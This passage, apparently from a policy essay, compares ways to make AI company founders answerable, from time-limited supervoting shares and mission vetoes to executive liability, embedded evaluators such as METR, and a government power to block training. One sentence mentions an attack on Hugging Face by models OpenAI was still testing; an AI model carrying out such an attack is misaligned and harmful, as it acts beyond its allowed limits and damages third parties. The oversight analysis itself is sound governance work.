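| Right to sue for people other than shareholders | Someone to answer to, and a consequence | A state legislature |
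| Disclosure at the level of a listed company | Information | The company or a legislature |
| Mandatory board committee on AI safety | Directors to answer to, and information | A state legislature |
| Court review of how a company makes safety decisions | A standard | The courts or a legislature |
| Personal liability for executives | A consequence | A legislature |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Information | The company, unless a law requires it |
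| Government power to block training and releases | All four parts, for the risks it covers | Congress and the president |

### Time limits on supervoting shares

A time limit on supervoting shares would convert them into ordinary shares after a fixed period, such as seven years. Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes would drop from 60.8% to about 13%, and he would need other shareholders' support to choose the board. The effect at SpaceX would be smaller because Musk owns so much of the company. If he held 42.5% of the shares, the figure in an early version of its prospectus, and the holders of 80% of all shares voted, he would still have 53% of the votes cast.

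Founders who already have control have little reason to accept limits on it, so investors have the best chance of securing limits before a company goes public, while it still needs their money. A stock exchange could require every company it lists to limit founder control, but it might lose business to a rival exchange.

A time limit on a founder's extra voting power makes the founder answerable to investors, who will mostly judge by financial results. The evidence that unequal votes do more harm as a company ages is also about share prices. At Anthropic, ending the founders' special share early would give power to public shareholders, some of whom might prefer faster growth to more safety testing. A time limit suits Meta better, because Meta has no mission guardian whom investors might oppose. Even there, it would help the public only when neglecting the public also hurt the share price.

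### A mission veto that the founder cannot revoke

Suppose an AI company's charter prohibited it from releasing a model that had failed a safety test unless an independent panel agreed. The panel's members would choose their own successors, and nobody could change the rule without the panel's consent. Even if the founder replaced every director, the company could not release the model without the panel's agreement.

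The founder and the board would have to accept this restriction, and they are most likely to do so when the company is young and the promise requires them to give up little. Weiss points out that if the veto were granted by contract instead of in the charter, and honouring it became very expensive, shareholders might argue that the directors had a duty to break the contract and pay compensation. Weiss thinks such a suit would probably fail because the shareholders would have to overcome the business judgment rule, but no court has settled the matter.

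A founder could also bypass the panel by using a power that the veto does not cover, as Unilever did with the board of Ben & Jerry's. If the panel controlled only public releases, the company could license the model privately to a partner or use it for its own research. A broader veto would be harder to avoid, but the panel would then have to make many of the decisions that managers now make, with less knowledge of the technology. The panel would also depend on the company to run the safety test properly and report the result honestly.

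### Letting outsiders sue

Tallarita argues that AI companies should give outsiders real powers to enforce the mission and strong incentives to use them. He takes the idea from James Madison, who wanted the ambitions of rival officials to keep each other in check because nobody could rely on their virtue. Companies already pay outsiders in ways that encourage them to increase profits. Tallarita wants similar incentives for safety, though he admits that designing them may be impossible.

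A state legislature could try to make a controlling founder answerable by letting the attorney general or approved charities, as well as shareholders, enforce the balancing duty in public benefit corporations. It could also let successful plaintiffs recover their legal costs. The directors would then answer to someone who did not profit from the company's growth.

But courts would apply the same lenient standard to the new plaintiffs' suits as to shareholders' suits. The right to sue would be much more useful for enforcing a precise promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of a fixed amount of computing power for safety research. A judge could compare the promise with the company's records without deciding what benefits humanity. However, companies would probably make fewer precise promises if outsiders could enforce them.

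### Disclosure at the level of a listed company

Tallarita also wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, including ownership, executive pay, accounts, major contracts and dealings with people connected to the company. Companies could do this voluntarily, or legislatures could require it. He does not think public scrutiny can fully replace legal enforcement, but he considers it far better than secrecy.

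The listings of 2026 support him up to a point. SpaceX's prospectus showed how hard it would be to remove Musk, and Anthropic's made the rules of its Long-Term Benefit Trust public. OpenAI remains private and does not have to make such disclosures. But documents written for investors mostly show who has power and where the money goes. They would not normally reveal that a chief executive had shortened a safety test or denied safety researchers computing power. A disclosure rule meant to protect the public would have to require those facts too.

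### A safety committee on every board

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that state company law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, modelled on the committees that oversee accounts, executive pay and board nominations at listed companies. The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would arrange regular safety audits, recommend company-wide rules and set up a system for holding managers to them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the American venture capital association could publish a list of willing candidates. They accept that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

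The committee would give safety specialists a regular view of the company's work, which most boards lack. But it would not make a controlling founder answerable, because the founder's votes would elect its members and it would only make recommendations to the rest of the board. The rule would apply only to start-ups, so it would not cover Meta or Alphabet. If only Delaware adopted it, a founder who objected could reincorporate the company in Nevada.

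There may also be too few suitable candidates. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to do so. Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, thinks company rules already overvalue independence at the expense of industry knowledge. He warns that independent directors may come to see themselves as "bit players in a theatrical production scripted by the CEO". He also recommends a specialised committee to oversee legal compliance and the interests of the people a company affects, and wants directors to see for themselves how the AI works. He would broaden the pay committee's role to include hearing employees' concerns more generally. At an AI company, that could bring the board warnings from the people most likely to notice a problem first.

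### Review of the process behind safety decisions

Courts could judge how a company reached a safety decision without judging whether the decision was right. The law professor Stavros Gadinis proposed this "social business judgment" standard in Fortune in May 2026. He thinks Congress and regulators cannot write rules fast enough to keep up with AI, so the law should make companies write and follow their own rules properly.

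Under his proposal, a company would first have to adopt its safety policy through an open process, with expert evidence, named decision-makers and written reasons. It would then make specific senior officers responsible for carrying out the policy, including when a model crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. Finally, it would have to audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee with enough independence and expertise to act on them.

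Gadinis's standard is stricter than the existing duty of oversight, which directors breach only through bad faith. If an AI company released a model against its own policy and kept no record of who approved the exception or why, a judge could find a failure under this standard without knowing anything about the model. The task would be familiar to judges, who already examine the process a board follows when it sells a company.

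A careful process can still produce a reckless decision. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons, and its policy named the people who had to propose, approve and advise on changes. That would probably have satisfied much of Gadinis's test, although critics saw the change as a serious retreat. His proposal also doesn't settle who could sue. If only shareholders could, they would have little reason to challenge a badly made decision that earned them money.

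### Making executives personally liable

Investors can sue a chief executive personally for lying to them about revenue, but an executive who knowingly releases a dangerous model faces much less legal risk. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) proposes to close this gap by exposing the leaders of AI companies to lawsuits or prosecution. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and says that being legally responsible for their safety kept him awake at night, led him to look for dangers that were not on any checklist, and led him to make sure he heard bad news early. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he has a financial interest in companies whose leaders his proposal would affect.

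Most existing and proposed penalties fall on companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not fine their chief executives. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed American penalties that would also depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

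Such fines barely reduce a founder's own wealth. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Each of the seven founders who control the company owns roughly 1.4% of it, so a $1 billion fine would cut the value of each founder's stake by about $14 million. Each stake was worth about $20 billion when the company listed.

Tsetis would hold leaders responsible if they released a system they knew posed serious risks, underfunded or ignored their safety teams, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He does not say whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. The condition on hiding problems is the easiest to apply. The condition on releasing risky systems is far too broad, because the heads of the leading AI companies openly say that their technology poses serious risks. A workable law would have to define which risks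 an executive may take.

British banking law shows how a law could hold executives personally responsible. Since 2016, a bank's senior managers have needed a regulator's approval, and each has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers also commit a crime if the bank fails, they knew that a decision might cause it to fail, and their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

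The British rules have two advantages over a test based only on what an executive knew. They make clear in advance who is responsible for what, so managers cannot easily blame one another afterwards. And an executive who avoids finding out about a danger may still have failed to take reasonable steps, whereas a test of knowledge alone would give a chief executive a reason to stay ignorant and to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

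But the banking rules work because banks have a detailed rulebook and a regulator that inspects them. If a legislature copied only the personal penalties, courts would have to decide case by case, after the harm, what counted as reasonable steps. Harsh penalties might also drive cautious people out of the job and leave it to less cautious ones. If the company or its insurer could pay the fine, it would do little to deter the executive.

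Strine suggests that a company whose AI harms someone should at first have to pay whether or not it was careless, because the victim could hardly prove what went wrong inside the system. Later, the law could allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safe. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent company would have to, and if no company in the chain could cover the damage, the individual investors would. A founder could then no longer protect a fortune by putting a risky project into a poorly funded subsidiary. Compensation works best for harms with identifiable victims and helps much less with a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

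### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, almost the same access as its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can examine the evidence and publish its conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, though it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

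OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's review of an Anthropic report from August shows what outsiders can learn from private documents. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers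 needed both versions to see how much doubt it left out.

The evaluators can inform the public but cannot order the company to do anything. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the evaluators moved in, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's independence criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but social ties like these are harder to regulate.

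Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, whose agency can order it to change. Amodei or his board could end METR's access, although they would have to explain why, and investors, customers and journalists would probably suspect a serious problem. The arrangement is valuable while the company wants it, but it protects the public least when a founder has something to hide, which is when protection matters most.

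### A government power to block training

Amodei has proposed giving the government the authority that METR lacks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the five principles for American legislation that he set out in a November 2026 essay. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

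The testing principle includes the strongest power, which would let the government block a model's training, its use inside the company or its commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would cover dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was still testing.

Amodei's demands have grown during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing and thought tougher rules might become necessary later. At that time, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked companies to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The November plan would put evaluators inside every company permanently.

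Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei accepts that such voluntary steps are not enough, writing that a single unsafe company could endanger the public even if most companies behaved safely.

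An agency with these powers would have a standard to apply, information from tests and evaluators, and a way to stop a founder before any harm occurred. It would also not depend on founders' consent, since neither Zuckerberg nor Musk could vote it away. But its standard would be avoiding unacceptable risk, which is much narrower than benefiting humanity, so a founder could meet it while keeping the benefits of AI for a few rich customers.

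The agency would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with a different proposal, under which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate each model before its release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the centre keeping up. Amodei's plan would let the agency block releases, but an overworked agency might rarely be confident enough to do so. The institute counts only about five frontier laboratories, though, and thinks the government could assess them faster itself than through a new industry of private assessors.

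A more troubling objection is that the government may not want to slow AI down, or may use its power for other purposes. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said "We need to win this SI race absolutely", meaning the race to superintelligence. President Trump has also put the commission's chairman on a task force that manages the government's relations with companies the commission is investigating. The administration has already punished Anthropic over its limits on military use, and it could use a power to block training in the same way. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Published reasons and a right of appeal to the courts would help, but they would also slow down an agency that might need to act within days.

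Congress and the president would have to agree to all this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate after the midterm elections. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Voters seem more receptive. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

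If Congress acts, Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. States such as California have so far done more than Congress, so a weak federal law that overrode theirs could leave founders less answerable than before.

### Repair the company, or regulate it from outside?

Fan, Nguyen and Gadinis want to improve AI companies' decision-making from within. Tallarita has similar hopes but regards company reforms as a stopgap until governments act, and warns that relying on self-regulation could be a fatal mistake. Weiss doubts that special corporate structures can reliably protect the public, and thinks lawmakers should not treat them as a standard for other companies to meet.

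Weiss considers a structure worth adopting only if it improves decisions and does not harm society more than it helps. Outside pressure on the guardians, or their limited knowledge of the technology, may prevent any improvement. Investors will also pay less for the company's shares if they cannot decide when to sell it, and founders may work less hard if guardians can dismiss them on debatable safety grounds. Society then loses useful products as well as dangerous ones.

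Weiss is also sceptical of limits on profit, like the caps OpenAI gave up in 2025. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to new models or to win a customer for its own services, and a cap on its returns doesn't remove those motives. Investors whose future gains are limited may also be less willing to give up income now for safety work that pays off later.

The argument about cost is weakest for frontier AI companies. As Weiss acknowledges, famous founders can persuade investors to accept unusual terms, and Anthropic's early fundraising was ten to twenty times the usual amount. An ordinary start-up might not survive a mission guardian, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised vast sums with one. The arguments about pressure and competence are harder to answer, and the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman illustrates both. If Lévesque is right that financial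 interests have prevailed under every structure so far, better committees may not change much either.

According to Weiss, guardians could work if they are exceptionally competent and the company does not depend too heavily on any one investor, founder or supplier. Weiss also finds that they do better on questions that call for policy judgement more than technical knowledge. A body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust might therefore be well suited to deciding whether Anthropic should sell to a particular army, but poorly suited to deciding whether a training run is safe. Government specialists, or evaluators with legal powers, could make the technical decisions.

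Like the guardians, regulators know less than the engineers they supervise, and companies can lobby the politicians who appoint regulators. Strine worries about this lobbying and proposes that a large majority of shareholders approve any plan for political spending, although at SpaceX Musk would probably have such a majority by himself. But a national law can cover every company in the country, which no company's own structure can do. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 partly because its staff could take their work to Microsoft, where the board had no authority. If the same safety rules had applied at Microsoft, the staff could still have left OpenAI, but they would have had to leave the country to escape the rules.
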